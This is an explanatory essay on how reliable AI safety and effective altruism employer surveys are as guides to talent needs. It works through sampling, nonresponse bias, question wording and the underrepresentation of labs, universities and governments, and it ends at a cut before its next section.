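# How far surveys of AI safety employers can be trusted: sampling, question wording and incentives

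## What the surveys are and how an answer becomes a headline

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, policy work, and running the organisations that do both. The field developed in close contact with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Since 2016, organisations in and around AI safety and EA have regularly run leader surveys. In these questionnaires or interviews, people who run organisations or hire for them say which kinds of staff their organisation or the field as a whole lacks. Some organisers also ask how much money a good hire is worth.

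Most of the surveys' organisers advise or train people the respondents might hire. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, MATS places aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, including the leaders' meeting where several of the surveys took place. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worked on a recent survey. The organisers' readers are job seekers, donors and one another, and the results affect what people do. 80,000 Hours wrote in *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) that the answers help to inform its career recommendations. It had also shifted its material towards people already involved in the movement, because it agreed with the leaders that reaching new people was not the bottleneck. MATS used its interviews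 of early 2024 to decide whom to admit. In their write-up of those interviews, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues concluded that the programme should lean towards "Iterators", their word for researchers who get through experiments quickly. One reader replied that the report had made them see such people as more important too. The audience can also be large, as when 80,000 Hours sent out *Survey results* (2025) in a newsletter with more than 500,000 subscribers.

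These publications report rather different shortages. At the end of 2025 MATS concluded from a second round of interviews that the field has too few senior researchers who can supervise juniors. The people who answered 80,000 Hours found it hard to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field. BlueDot Impact's announcement of an online event, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, describes the biggest bottleneck as programme managers, operators, founders and the like. All three may be right, since a field can lack several kinds of people at once and the organisers asked different people different things. But a student deciding what to learn cannot act on all three, and knowing how each finding came about helps in choosing between them.

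### The main surveys

The early surveys covered EA organisations in general. In August 2016, 80,000 Hours surveyed 16 of them, and it published the answers the following March in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). The 16 included two AI groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, as well as Animal Charity Evaluators and GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a longer survey, which 80,000 Hours gave to people at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, and emailed to others to fill gaps in coverage. It did much the same in 2018. CEA and 80,000 Hours prepared the next round, which CEA staff wrote up in *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* (2019). Rethink Priorities surveyed people at a similar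 meeting, the Meta Coordination Forum, in 2024.

Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at organisations devoted to AI (AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI), and a few more worked at institutes that study AI among other risks. Figures from those years therefore describe EA organisations, and they apply to AI safety employers only so far as those employers resemble the other EA organisations.

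Surveys confined to AI safety came later. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, wrote to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, the research group Redwood and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of the organisations in these surveys. They asked what the field needed, and respondents answered for themselves rather than for their employers. The two MATS reports, the 2025 newsletter and BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, a short article about small organisations, also cover only AI safety. In 2026 a small independent project, run by people trying to enter the field, interviewed staff about hiring generalists. Most of those staff worked in governance or at field-building organisations, which develop people or infrastructure for AI safety.

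A dash in the table means the organiser gave no number. The figures of 44 and 55 invitations are sums of those who answered and those who did not.

| When | Source | Method | Invited | Answered | Respondents | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2016 | 80,000 Hours | Questionnaire | – | 16 organisations | One answer per organisation | EA in general |
| Aug 2017 | 80,000 Hours | Questionnaire | 44 | 38 | Mostly senior staff, two major donors | EA in general |
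| June 2018 | 80,000 Hours | Questionnaire | 55 | 37 | Leaders and managers | EA in general |
| July 2019 | *EA Leaders Forum survey* | Questionnaire | 56 | 33 | Leaders, other staff, donors and advisers | EA in general |
| 2023 | Justen and colleagues | Questionnaire | 54 | 19 | Technical and governance experts | AI safety only |
| 2024 | Rethink Priorities | Questionnaire | – (forum); about 100 other organisations | 25 (forum); 7 (others) | Forum attendees; staff elsewhere | EA in general |
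| Early 2024 | yams and colleagues | Interview synthesis | – | 31 interviews | Researchers, leaders, funders, policy experts | AI safety only, technical |
| Late 2025 | MATS | Interview synthesis | – | 23 interviews | Hiring managers, research leads, funders | AI safety only |
| 2025 | 80,000 Hours | Questionnaire, reported as prose | – | 38 | People running organisations | AI safety only |
| No date | BlueDot Impact | Interview synthesis | – | "10+" | Hiring managers at small organisations | AI safety only |
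| 2026 | Independent project on generalist staff | Interview synthesis | About 20 organisations | 7 interviews, 1 written answer | Senior staff, mostly in field-building and governance | AI safety only |

The "answered" column mixes units. 80,000 Hours counted organisations in 2016 and people from 2017. Large organisations supplied several people each, and Open Philanthropy accounts for five of the 38 in 2017, four of the 37 in 2018 and six of the 33 in 2019. In the 2026 project, two of the seven interviews were with the same person. Headcounts can also differ between sources. The CEA staff member who compared 2018 with 2019 used 38 respondents for 2018, while 80,000 Hours reports 37.

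Questionnaires and interview syntheses go wrong in different ways. A questionnaire gives everybody the same wording, and readers can check the summary against the counts if the organiser publishes them, but nobody can ask a respondent what a tick meant. 80,000 Hours ran into this problem in 2018 and considered interviewing fewer people the next time, at enough length to understand "what they really mean". An interviewer can ask, but also decides what counts as a common view. yams and colleagues reported a "collective, distilled consensus" from anonymous conversations. At MATS in 2025, John Teichman alone conducted all 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which he describes as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". A reader could not tell if, say, four of the 23 had disagreed with its main finding. BlueDot Impact went further and combined what several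 employers had told it into composite job profiles. Only the questionnaires are much use for estimating how many employers share a need, though the interviews are probably better for finding out what employers mean by it.

### From target population to headline

To find out what employers need, surveyors define a target population, draw up an invitation list and put a question to the people who respond. The answers are then summarised, and the summary is turned into a headline. Error can enter at each step. In 2018, for example, 80,000 Hours told its readers that, according to the leaders surveyed, the EA community as a whole would most need more government and policy experts, a claim based on 23 ticks on a form.

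The *target population is* all the employers or jobs that the organiser wants to draw conclusions about. 80,000 Hours was unusually explicit that it wanted at least one person from every organisation that has full-time staff and whose founders identify strongly with effective altruism. That rule excludes the Against Malaria Foundation, for instance, although some people in the movement donate to it. The boundary is harder to draw for AI safety, because no agreed register settles whether a university group with two students on safety projects counts as an employer. People who survey the movement's ordinary members have the same trouble. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* acknowledges that there is "no known-to-be-representative sampling frame".

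A survey's *sampling frame* is the list of people invited to take it. *Coverage error* occurs when part of the target population had no chance of being invited. The 2018 list had 55 names, largely people at that year's Leaders Forum, with the previous year's participants added by email. Organisers in this field mostly invite people they know. Justen and colleagues acknowledged this about their own list of 54, and advised readers to take the results as "what the AI safety experts who are well-known to experienced CEA employees think".

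Of the 55 people on the 2018 list, 37 responded. *Nonresponse bias* is error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who were invited but didn't answer. If the 18 who didn't respond were mostly busy with government work, for example, the count for policy experts would be off even if the list was good.

80,000 Hours asked which kinds of talent the movement as a whole would "need more of" over the following five years. Respondents could pick up to six items from a list of more than twenty. A tick could mean one person or fifty, needed that year or in 2023. "Need more of" is also ambiguous. When CEA repeated the question in 2019, a reader of the *EA Leaders Forum survey* pointed out that it could mean how much of a skill the movement will need or how much that need will increase, and suggested a separate 0 to 10 scale for each. With wording this ambiguous, respondents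 answer different questions, and the organiser adds up their answers as if they had all answered the same one.

An answer can be wrong even when the question is clear. Respondents may not know, may not have thought about it, or may have a reason to prefer one answer. 80,000 Hours believed that many people had answered quickly and from the gut. It reports that in 2017 many inverted their answers to one of the harder questions, writing 1/x where they meant x. Questions about money are also subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay or accept and what they do when the money is real. Respondents may also give a strategic answer, one chosen for its expected effect on funders, applicants or readers. For the answers about policy experts, ignorance is the more likely problem. Only 7 respondents ticked policy experts as a need of their own organisation, while 23 ticked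 them as a need of the movement, so at least 16 people reported a shortage that they did not have as employers. They may well have been right, but they were judging it from outside. 80,000 Hours could not say whether the experts were meant to work in government, in policy jobs at outside organisations, or at organisations that they would have to found.

The organiser then summarises the answers, and small choices at this stage can change the result. In a table in its 2018 article, 80,000 Hours added the ticks for "my org" to the ticks for "EA as a whole" and ranked the skills by the sum. Operations staff come first with 41. Policy experts get 7 + 23 = 30 and share fourth place with machine learning expertise, at 11 + 19. Ranking by "my org" alone would have put policy experts in joint tenth place, level with marketing staff. The table also omits the number of people who answered each question.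 (The average over all questions was 25, and the lowest 18; the individual figures are in a separate presentation.) Comparing years requires further choices. The *EA Leaders Forum survey* multiplies the 2018 counts by 33/38, because fewer people answered in 2019, and then by 351/308, because those people ticked more boxes. The two corrections almost cancel. The first alone would have turned 20 ticks in 2018 into 17, so a skill with 20 ticks in both years would have appeared to grow.

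The last link is the headline, the one sentence that readers remember. In its conclusion, 80,000 Hours named five fields, including policy expertise, as the movement's "greatest talent needs", and no longer distinguished what leaders wanted for themselves from what they thought others should have. It added that the needs seemed stable, so building these skills could be worthwhile in the long run. The error to look for at this link is a headline that covers more employers than the summary does or makes a stronger claim.

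CEA's 2019 write-up included a passage on whom the data did not represent, but its title undercut that caveat, and readers complained that the post looked like the view of the movement's leadership. CEA's executive director agreed with them in the comments. He wrote that the post "kind of frames this as 'EA leaders think X'", when the truth was closer to the opinion of "some people that CEA staff think it's useful to get together for an event". He thought that readers should change their minds less in response to the opinion of such a group than to the view of EA leaders.

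### Bias and sampling error

In 2017, too, exactly 23 respondents had ticked government and policy experts as something the movement needed. Most of the other answers had changed little, and 80,000 Hours wrote that this gave it more confidence in the earlier results. Whether that added confidence was justified depends on which kind of error one is worried about.

*Sampling error* is variation in a result due to which people happened to be asked, so it can make the result too high in one survey and too low in the next. *Bias* is error in the same direction each time someone repeats the survey by the same method. Coverage error and nonresponse bias are both examples.

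Suppose that 200 organisations employ people in AI safety and that 80 of them, or 40 per cent, need senior researchers more than anything else. The organiser of a survey knows 100 of the 200. Senior researchers are the greatest need at 60 of the organisations it knows and at 20 of the others. The organiser surveys a random sample of the 100 it knows, and everyone replies truthfully.

- With 10 answers, the share who say they need senior researchers will usually land somewhere between 30 and 90 per cent.
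- With 40 answers, it will usually land between 48 and 72 per cent.
- With all 100 answers, it is exactly 60 per cent.

Once all 100 answers are in, the sampling error is gone but the 20-point bias remains. The typical total error is the square root of (bias² + sampling error²), where the sampling error is the standard deviation of the result. Here that gives about 25 points for 10 answers, 21 for 40 and 20 for all 100, so collecting ten times as many answers reduces the error by only five points. In one respect the survey with 40 answers is worse than the one with 10, because its narrower range excludes the true value of 40 per cent, while the wider range around 10 answers includes it.

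A complete invitation list would remove the coverage error, but the result could still be biased by who replies. Suppose the organiser writes to all 200 organisations, of which 80 (40 per cent) need senior researchers. If 60 per cent of those 80 reply, because the subject interests them, but only 30 per cent of the other 120 do, the organiser gets 48 + 36 = 84 answers, a respectable number, and reports that 57 per cent of organisations need senior researchers.

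When much the same people answer much the same questions a year later, as in 2017 and 2018, that is decent evidence that the first result didn't depend on who happened to respond that week. It is hardly any evidence that the list of people invited was representative. Testing that requires asking people who were not on the list, which 80,000 Hours did once, over a question about donations. The median leader in 2018 considered a fund for animal welfare one tenth as cost-effective as a fund for building the EA community. 80,000 Hours then wrote to 20 people who were working, or had worked, at GiveWell or at animal and poverty charities, most of which its main survey had left out. Thirteen replied, and their median rated the animal fund a third more cost-effective than the community fund. They presumably leaned towards their own causes, as 80,000 Hours had expected, so they are no better a sample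 of the whole movement than the leaders were. But another 37 answers from the original list would not have revealed the difference.

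## Who is invited and who answers

Inviting acquaintances may be the only quick way to reach people who hire for AI safety, but it makes the answers depend on whom the organiser knows as well as on what employers need.

### Where the lists came from

The surveys of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2024 started from the guest list of CEA's invitation-only Leaders Forum. CEA sent about 100 invitations to the first forum, in 2016, which had no particular topic, and 62 people came. In 2017 it narrowed the subject to the growth and health of the EA movement and invited fewer people, as a CEA employee explained in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, the write-up of the 2019 survey. A meeting on that subject tends to attract people who work on building the movement, and 80,000 Hours warned its readers in 2017 that such a group would probably take "an unusually positive view" of that work. One 2017 participant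 commented on 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community* that he was not sure how representative the group was of the community's leaders.

CEA has described its selection for 2019 in the most detail. One employee asked some outside advisers for names and drew up a long list, and three people voted yes, no or maybe on each name. The initial list had 58 people. CEA wanted people who shape the overall direction of the movement, whatever cause they work on. A critic replied that such a list depends much more on personal connections than one made by inviting one person from every organisation of a certain type. Few respondents worked on AI full time. Of the employers that *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) names, only DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are devoted to AI, and each had one respondent.

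CEA announced the 2023 forum as a meeting of key people in community building, and said that it was not aimed at important figures outside that work. That year its staff wrote separately to 54 experts about the needs of AI safety. They warned that experienced CEA employees knew these experts well, which matters most for questions that involve CEA itself. Most respondents thought that contact with EA improves people's AI safety work, but Justen and colleagues advised caution about this result because CEA is less likely to know experts who think that EA makes such work worse.

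Rethink Priorities noted that invitations to the 2024 forum had a particular focus on EA branding and funding decisions, and that some guests were invited because they worked in communications or fundraising. The median respondent rated outreach to very rich people as 7.5 times as valuable as outreach to students at top universities, and outreach to sympathetic media as 5.5 times as valuable. Rethink Priorities warned that the choice of guests might have influenced these figures. Respondents also put media experience among the skills most worth recruiting for. Rethink Priorities gave no separate warning about that finding, but it needs one just as much, since respondents who work in communications will probably think of communications skills.

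In 2025, MATS chose organisations according to "MATS Research's understanding of the AI Safety ecosystem" instead of using a guest list. It drew on several categories: funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. This is an improvement because no whole category can be left out by accident, but MATS could still only pick organisations it had heard of within each category. It interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work. It does not report how many people it approached, so nobody else can calculate a response rate.

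When the employers in a survey come from one network and recruit from the same pool, their answers about staffing mainly show what that pool lacks. Employers judge a shortage against the people who usually apply. In 2018 philosophy came last among the skills that leaders wanted, and 80,000 Hours attributed this to a glut of philosophy graduates in the EA community. It suspected that most of the other low scores had the same cause. An organisation that recruits from engineering departments or the civil service has no such glut and may be short of quite different people.

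### Response rates and nonresponse bias

A response rate alone does not reveal how wrong a result is. Let *p* be the share of invited people who did not answer, *R* the average among those who did, and *N* the average that the silent ones would have given. The average for the whole list is then (1 − *p*)*R* + *pN*. Subtracting this from *R* gives the error that nonresponse causes:

nonresponse bias = *p* × (*R* − *N*)

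The bias that nonresponse adds to a survey's average equals the share of invited people who don't answer times the difference between the average answers of respondents and those nonrespondents would have given. Even a very low response rate therefore adds no bias if the two averages are the same, but if they differ, the bias grows in proportion to the share who don't answer.

Of the 54 experts on the 2023 list, 19 answered and 35 did not, so *p* is 35/54, or 65 per cent. Suppose that 12 of the 19 (63 per cent) say the field's greatest need is information security experts, and that 15 of the other 35 (43 per cent) would have said so. The organiser would then report 63 per cent, when the figure for the whole list is 27 of 54, or 50 per cent. This 13-point error is *p* times the 20-point difference between the two groups.

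The last column of the table applies the same invented difference of 20 points to the real response rates.

| Survey | Asked | Answered | Response rate | Bias if the silent differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | 44 | 38 | 86% | 3 points |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | 55 | 37 | 67% | 7 points |
| *EA Leaders Forum*, 2019 | 56 | 33 | 59% | 8 points |
| Justen and colleagues, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 35% | 13 points |
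| Rethink Priorities, 2024, forum | 39 attendees | 25 | 64% | 7 points |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024, other organisations | about 100 | 7 | 7% | 19 points |

The real difference is unknown because *N* is the average answer of the people who did not respond, but the extremes can be calculated. With 12 of 19 respondents in favour, the share for the whole 2023 list could be as low as 22 per cent, if none of the 35 non-respondents agreed, or as high as 87 per cent, if all of them did. If 24 of the 38 respondents in 2017 had been in favour, also 63 per cent, the share for that whole list would have been between 55 and 68 per cent. The 2017 survey is therefore a much more reliable guide to the views of everyone on its invitation list, but this does not show whether the list was well chosen.

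Some of the response rates are less comparable than they look. The 39 people counted in 2024 were those who attended the forum, so the count leaves out anyone who declined the invitation. In 2017, when somebody did not answer, 80,000 Hours asked the next most senior person in the organisation where necessary. This hardly affects the rate, since even if substitutes stood in for all six missing people, 32 of the 38 people first asked had answered, or 84 per cent. But a deputy may see different gaps from the director. At the same meeting, only 22 people, about 60 per cent of those attending, filled in a second 80,000 Hours questionnaire, which asked what was holding the movement back.

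Respondents also skip questions. In 2018, two thirds of the 55 people invited responded to the survey, but only 18, a third of those invited, put a value on adding people to the community who could fill particular jobs, such as AI safety research or a government security post. The finding that EA improves AI safety work is based on 14 answers, from about a quarter of the experts CEA approached.

The direction of the bias is mostly guesswork, though there is a clue for 2019. When critics listed organisations they would have expected to see, a CEA employee replied in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum* that some of these had people on the invitation list who did not attend or did not fill in the survey. Nonresponse had apparently narrowed an already narrow list. For questions about hiring, the bias could go either way. Managers with many vacancies may be too busy to reply, or managers with none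 may see no point in it. The second seems likelier to lead to an overstated shortage, and the small 2026 project on generalist staff hints at how that could happen. One of the leaders it reached said that generalist hiring was not among the organisation's main problems, because a referral had recently solved it. Other leaders in that position may not have replied.

### The comparison sample of 2018

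In 2018, 80,000 Hours checked whether its list of invitees was skewed, and its check is the most thorough that any organiser of these surveys has published. It first sorted respondents by what they worked on. Ten worked on the long-term future, eight on research into priorities and the like, seven on movement building, four on animal welfare, two on poverty and five on something else. 80,000 Hours pointed out that this uneven mix could reflect the leaders' opinions, with no bias in the invitations, because leaders who become convinced that a problem is the most important one will go and work on it.

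It then gave each organisation one vote, split between that organisation's respondents, and none of the conclusions changed substantially. This shows that a few large organisations had not decided the outcome. Reweighting cannot correct for organisations with no respondents, however, because they have zero weight under either method.

The comparison sample of 13 people from GiveWell and from animal and poverty charities did address that gap. They were insiders, since they had thought of themselves primarily as effective altruists before taking their current jobs, but most of their employers were outside the main survey.

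The animal welfare and poverty staff rated their own causes higher than the main sample did. The six animal welfare staff who ranked all four charitable funds gave 64 per cent of their votes for the best one to the animal welfare fund, against 4 per cent in the main sample. The five who worked on poverty gave 40 per cent to the global development fund, against 7 per cent in the main sample. Asked about the movement's bottleneck, the leaders wanted to turn moderately involved people into dedicated ones and to make those more effective. The nine people from animal and poverty charities who answered this question placed the bottleneck earlier, in getting people interested and helping them take a first step, such as donating or becoming vegetarian.

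80,000 Hours found the details somewhat reassuring. Nearly half of the comparison group's votes went to the community fund or the long-term future fund, while nobody in the main sample who worked on movement building or the long-term future thought direct work on poverty or animals was equally cost-effective. The leaders' favourites still came out well ahead when 80,000 Hours pooled the two groups, which it thought gave a sample closer to the real mix of people doing direct work in these areas. But the pooled sample had 27 leaders and only 11 other people, so the leaders' answers determine most medians. The ranking might well have been different if the proportions had been reversed.

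An appendix reports how much compensation six people from the comparison group said they would need today for losing a typical recent hire for three years. Their median was $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, compared with $3 million and $450,000 in the main survey. The main survey left out these employers, so anyone who applied its medians to them would overestimate the typical figure by a factor of about 11 for senior hires and 12 for junior ones.

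The same appendix reports how far the organisations felt that a lack of talent or money held them back. The comparison group answered on a scale from 1 to 5 and the leaders on one from 0 to 4. Subtracting one point from the comparison group's scores to align the scales gives averages of 2.6 for talent and 1.6 for money, very close to the leaders' 2.8 and 1.5. The median for talent is a full point lower. This may mean that the two groups felt a similar shortage but priced it very differently, though nine and six answers are too few to be confident.

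This test shows that surveying a different list of employers can produce very different answers, at least on money and on where recruitment gets stuck. Which skills employers on a broader list would have favoured is unknown, because 80,000 Hours published only stray remarks on skills and hiring from the comparison group, with no ranking of skills. One person thought that animal welfare most lacked management and operational skills, which agrees with the main survey, and another had not yet needed any help finding staff. The size of the gap can't be applied to AI safety either, because animal and poverty charities differ from the forum's organisations in their cause, their budgets and probably their pay. AI safety employers outside CEA's network might resemble those inside it much more closely, or might differ in some other way. A comparable test for AI safety would put the same questions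 to 20 hiring managers at employers that the forum does not reach, including frontier labs and universities.

Selection can also happen before anybody draws up a list. *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, an analysis from 80,000 Hours, compared the 2019 forum with an open survey of the movement's members. On average, forum guests wanted 54 per cent of resources to go to the long-term future and 24 per cent to nearer-term causes. Among members who described themselves as most engaged, 48 per cent named a long-term cause as the most important and 24 per cent a nearer-term one. The questions were different, but the close match suggests that the invitations had not picked out an unusual group of insiders. Commenters objected that people who disagreed with the leaders might have left or become less involved, so that the remaining members agreed by default. Nobody has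 made a similar comparison for staffing, but employers could drift away in the same way. If an organisation cannot find suitable people in the network and starts hiring elsewhere, its managers have less reason to attend the forum, and the survey loses an employer whose needs the network could not meet.

### When the guest list changes

A change in who attends a forum can look like a change in opinion. Between the 2023 and 2024 forums, respondents' agreement with the statement "We should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas" fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities reports a p-value of 0.002, which means that if both groups were drawn from a population with the same opinions, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand comparisons. Responses to the other AI safety statements included in both surveys did not differ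 significantly.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the p-value cannot show whether people changed their minds or the organiser invited a different mix of people. Suppose that people who work on communications and funding average 3 on the scale and everyone else averages 5. If the communications and funding people make up 10% of the guests one year and 60% the next, the average falls from 4.8 to 3.8 although nobody has changed their mind. Rethink Priorities warned that the composition of the forum might account for the drop. The direction of the change fits that explanation, because somebody responsible for the public image of EA has an obvious reason not to want AI to crowd out its other ideas. To find out, the organisers would have to compare the answers of people who took part in both years, even if there were only a dozen.

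The same doubt applies to staffing trends. Between 2017 and 2018, the number of respondents who said their own organisation would need more operations staff rose from 10 to 20. Four organisations were named for the first time in 2018: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, LessWrong, OpenAI and SparkWave. Each had one respondent, so they account for at most four of the ten extra responses. The rest may reflect a real change in need, different people answering for organisations surveyed in both years, or answers from the handful of respondents listed only as "other". Readers cannot tell which, because the results are anonymised.

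### What insiders know, and how to reach further

There is still a good case for asking insiders. The question of whether a field lacks people with research taste (the ability to pick promising research directions) makes sense mainly to someone who has supervised researchers. Insiders are also the right people to ask if the reader hopes to work for them. MATS found that employers in AI safety rely above all on having worked with a candidate or on an endorsement from a colleague they trust. A survey of that network covers much of the relevant job market for a job seeker who is already in it. 80,000 Hours similarly said in 2018 that representing only the listed organisations could be a strength or a weakness, depending on what one wants to know.

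There is no obvious alternative either, since no register of AI safety employers exists from which to draw a random sample. An open invitation replaces the organiser's selection with self-selection. Michel Justen and his colleagues tried one in 2023, posting many of the questions put to the forum's invitees on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, for any reader to answer. They received 36 responses and called them probably unrepresentative. These volunteers averaged 4.1, against 4.7 among the invitees, on whether to concentrate more on building particular fields, such as AI safety, than on building EA. Both groups were so small that chance alone could produce that gap. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* acknowledges that even the much larger survey of the movement's members leans towards subscribers to EA media.

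Insiders also tend to reply, so a survey limited to them can be less biased than one sent to every employer. The formula for nonresponse bias covers the whole target population if *p* is the share of employers whose answers are missing, whether they ignored the invitation or never received one. Suppose a forum's guest list covers half of all employers and 86 per cent of those invited respond. Answers are then missing from 57 per cent of employers. If the organiser instead e-mails every employer and only 7 per cent respond, as in 2024, answers are missing from 93 per cent. If those who answered differ from the rest by 20 points in both cases, the bias is 11 points for the forum and 19 for the mass e-mail.

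That calculation makes the forum survey look better than it should, however, because the organisations it missed probably differ more from its respondents than those Rethink Priorities missed differ from its own. Rethink Priorities thinks that many of its e-mails to about 100 organisations went to junk folders. Spam filtering has nothing to do with whether an employer is short of senior researchers, so the organisations lost that way may be much like the ones that answered. Organisations missing from the forum's guest list were left out because nobody at CEA thought of them or wanted them there, and they are more likely to have different needs. The main problem with the seven answers is that there are so few. Rethink Priorities had thought that the broader group might value hires less than the forum did, as the comparison sample had in 2018, but it saw no sign of this in the five answers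 it could use. The two attempts to find out how organisations beyond the forum value staff therefore disagree, and together they rest on eleven answers.

Chain referral could extend a list of employers without a register. The organiser asks each respondent to name, for example, three other employers that hire for AI safety work, invites those, and repeats the process until few new names appear. Well-connected organisations will turn up too often, so the organiser also asks how many other employers each respondent knows and weights each answer by one divided by that number. Suppose ten respondents know 20 employers each, and eight of the ten need senior researchers, while another ten know five employers each, and three of the ten need senior researchers. The unweighted share is 11 of 20, or 55 per cent. The weighted share is (8/20 + 3/5) ÷ (10/20 + 10/5), or 40 per cent. The method depends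 on respondents counting their contacts reasonably well, and it cannot reach an employer that nobody in the chain knows. With a few dozen answers, the weights would also make the result less stable. The main benefit for AI safety may be the list itself, which would show how many employers the usual surveys leave out.

Two independent lists would also help estimate the total number of employers. If a forum's guest list covers 50 employers, a job board covers 60, and 20 are on both, the guest list includes a third of the job board's employers. If it also includes a third of all employers, there are about 150 in total. Well-known employers tend to be on both lists, so the true number would probably be higher.

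Publishing the list of invitees makes it easier to produce this estimate and to judge who failed to answer. CEA declined to do so in 2019. One of its employees explained in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum* that he had meant to say which of the organisations named by a critic were on the list, but one of them asked not to be identified, and answering for all the others would have given it away. Some organisations prefer not to have a public connection with EA. The critic found CEA's approach an unsatisfying middle ground between a secret meeting and a transparent one, while an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought partial information was better than none. In 2023 CEA published the names of most of the people it had invited to the forum. If organisers can't disclose that much, counts by type of employer would be enough. A line such as "technical research groups: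 14 invited, 5 answered" identifies nobody, and readers could use it to see which employers' needs the results are most likely to miss.

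## Employers missing from the samples: frontier labs, universities and governments

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours listed how many people from each organisation had answered its surveys. Hardly any respondents worked at a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A few worked at universities, and neither list includes a government body.

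### Who answered

In 2017 one of the 38 respondents came from a lab, DeepMind. 80,000 Hours called DeepMind "a slightly odd inclusion" and said it used the response because the person had recently left a job at another of the surveyed organisations. The response is therefore weak evidence of what DeepMind needed. DeepMind is named only in an appendix, and the list in the main text apparently puts this respondent under "Other". 80,000 Hours also warned that Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was missing. A year later it had one respondent each from DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI.

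Universities were better represented than that suggests. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute were part of Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is part of Cambridge. If these institutes count as university employers, universities supplied five respondents in 2017 and, with CHAI, six in 2018. But of the four, only CHAI mainly did technical AI research, and an institute with close ties to EA may hire quite differently from an ordinary computer science department.

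The organisers deserve little blame for this gap, since they were surveying EA organisations in general. Two of the five people in 2018 whose employers were devoted to AI worked at labs. That is a reasonable share, but two people are too few to show what labs need. The field was also tiny at the time. One reader who remembers 2015 guesses that at most 30 people were then researching existential risk from AI. The gap matters more when someone applies the old results to today's field, where labs and government institutes employ far more people.

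Later organisers did reach the labs. Justen and colleagues invited OpenAI staff in 2023, and MATS interviewed lab employees in both of its rounds. In the first round, yams and colleagues ranked needs separately for labs and for small and growing organisations. They did not report how many interviewees each ranking was based on, and they left out governance organisations because they doubted they had enough data. MATS included government bodies in the second round but again did not report the number of interviewees by employer.

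It is harder to tell which kinds of employer the 2025 survey covered. 80,000 Hours describes its 38 respondents as "people running top organisations working on making AGI go well for humanity" and does not list the organisations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The organisers may have left out people such as the head of a safety team at OpenAI, who does not run the company, or they may have counted a team as an organisation. The results mean something different in each case.

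### How many people work where

The size of the gap depends on how many people in AI safety work for each type of employer. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public list, estimates the number of full-time staff at more than 100 organisations, about 1,100 people in all. The table below sorts its entries by type of employer. It leaves out three groups that have closed and the smaller of two entries for Apart Research, which the list includes twice by mistake. Some of the sorting is debatable, such as counting a Georgetown think tank as part of a university.

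The labs publish no such numbers. When they declined to give any to a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, her March 2026 column as reprinted in Mint, reports that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. The 2025 list has 105 people at the first three and none at xAI. The last row of the table uses Glass.ai's figure instead.

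| | Labs | Universities | Government | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours respondents, 2017 | 3% | 13% | none named | 84% |
| 80,000 Hours respondents, 2018 | 5% | 16% | none named | 78% |
| AI safety staff, 2025 list | 10% | 17% | 12% | 61% |
| AI safety staff, with Glass.ai's figure for labs | 28% | 13% | 10% | 49% |

The first two rows describe EA organisations, and the last two describe AI safety eight years later. The differences between them show how badly the old samples would fit the present field, but not that anyone made a mistake. The largest employer on the 2025 list, the UK's AI Security Institute, has 75 people and did not exist until 2023.

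The share of staff at labs ranges from a tenth to more than a quarter, depending on the count. Much of that range comes from different definitions of safety work. Glass.ai looked for anyone who keeps models secure, aligns them with human values or stops them from harming users' mental health, and it included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. It found 119 people at Anthropic. The 2025 list has 40, which its compiler estimated from research agendas and publications, counting teams that work full time on technical safety. Anthropic objected that even 119 was much too low and said that safety work was part of all its main teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low. None of the three offered a better estimate, although only the labs could supply one, and they have an obvious interest in a high figure.

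The numbers for the other employers are rough too. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a CHAI researcher put the centre's technical staff at about 18, not the 10 listed, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to anything called a safety organisation. An employee of a Cambridge centre said its count was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. The compiler described the final figures as intuitive guesses. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's staffing from the following spring, Zurek (2026) still asks for a reasonably reliable headcount across all types of institution.

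### Hiring that outsiders never see

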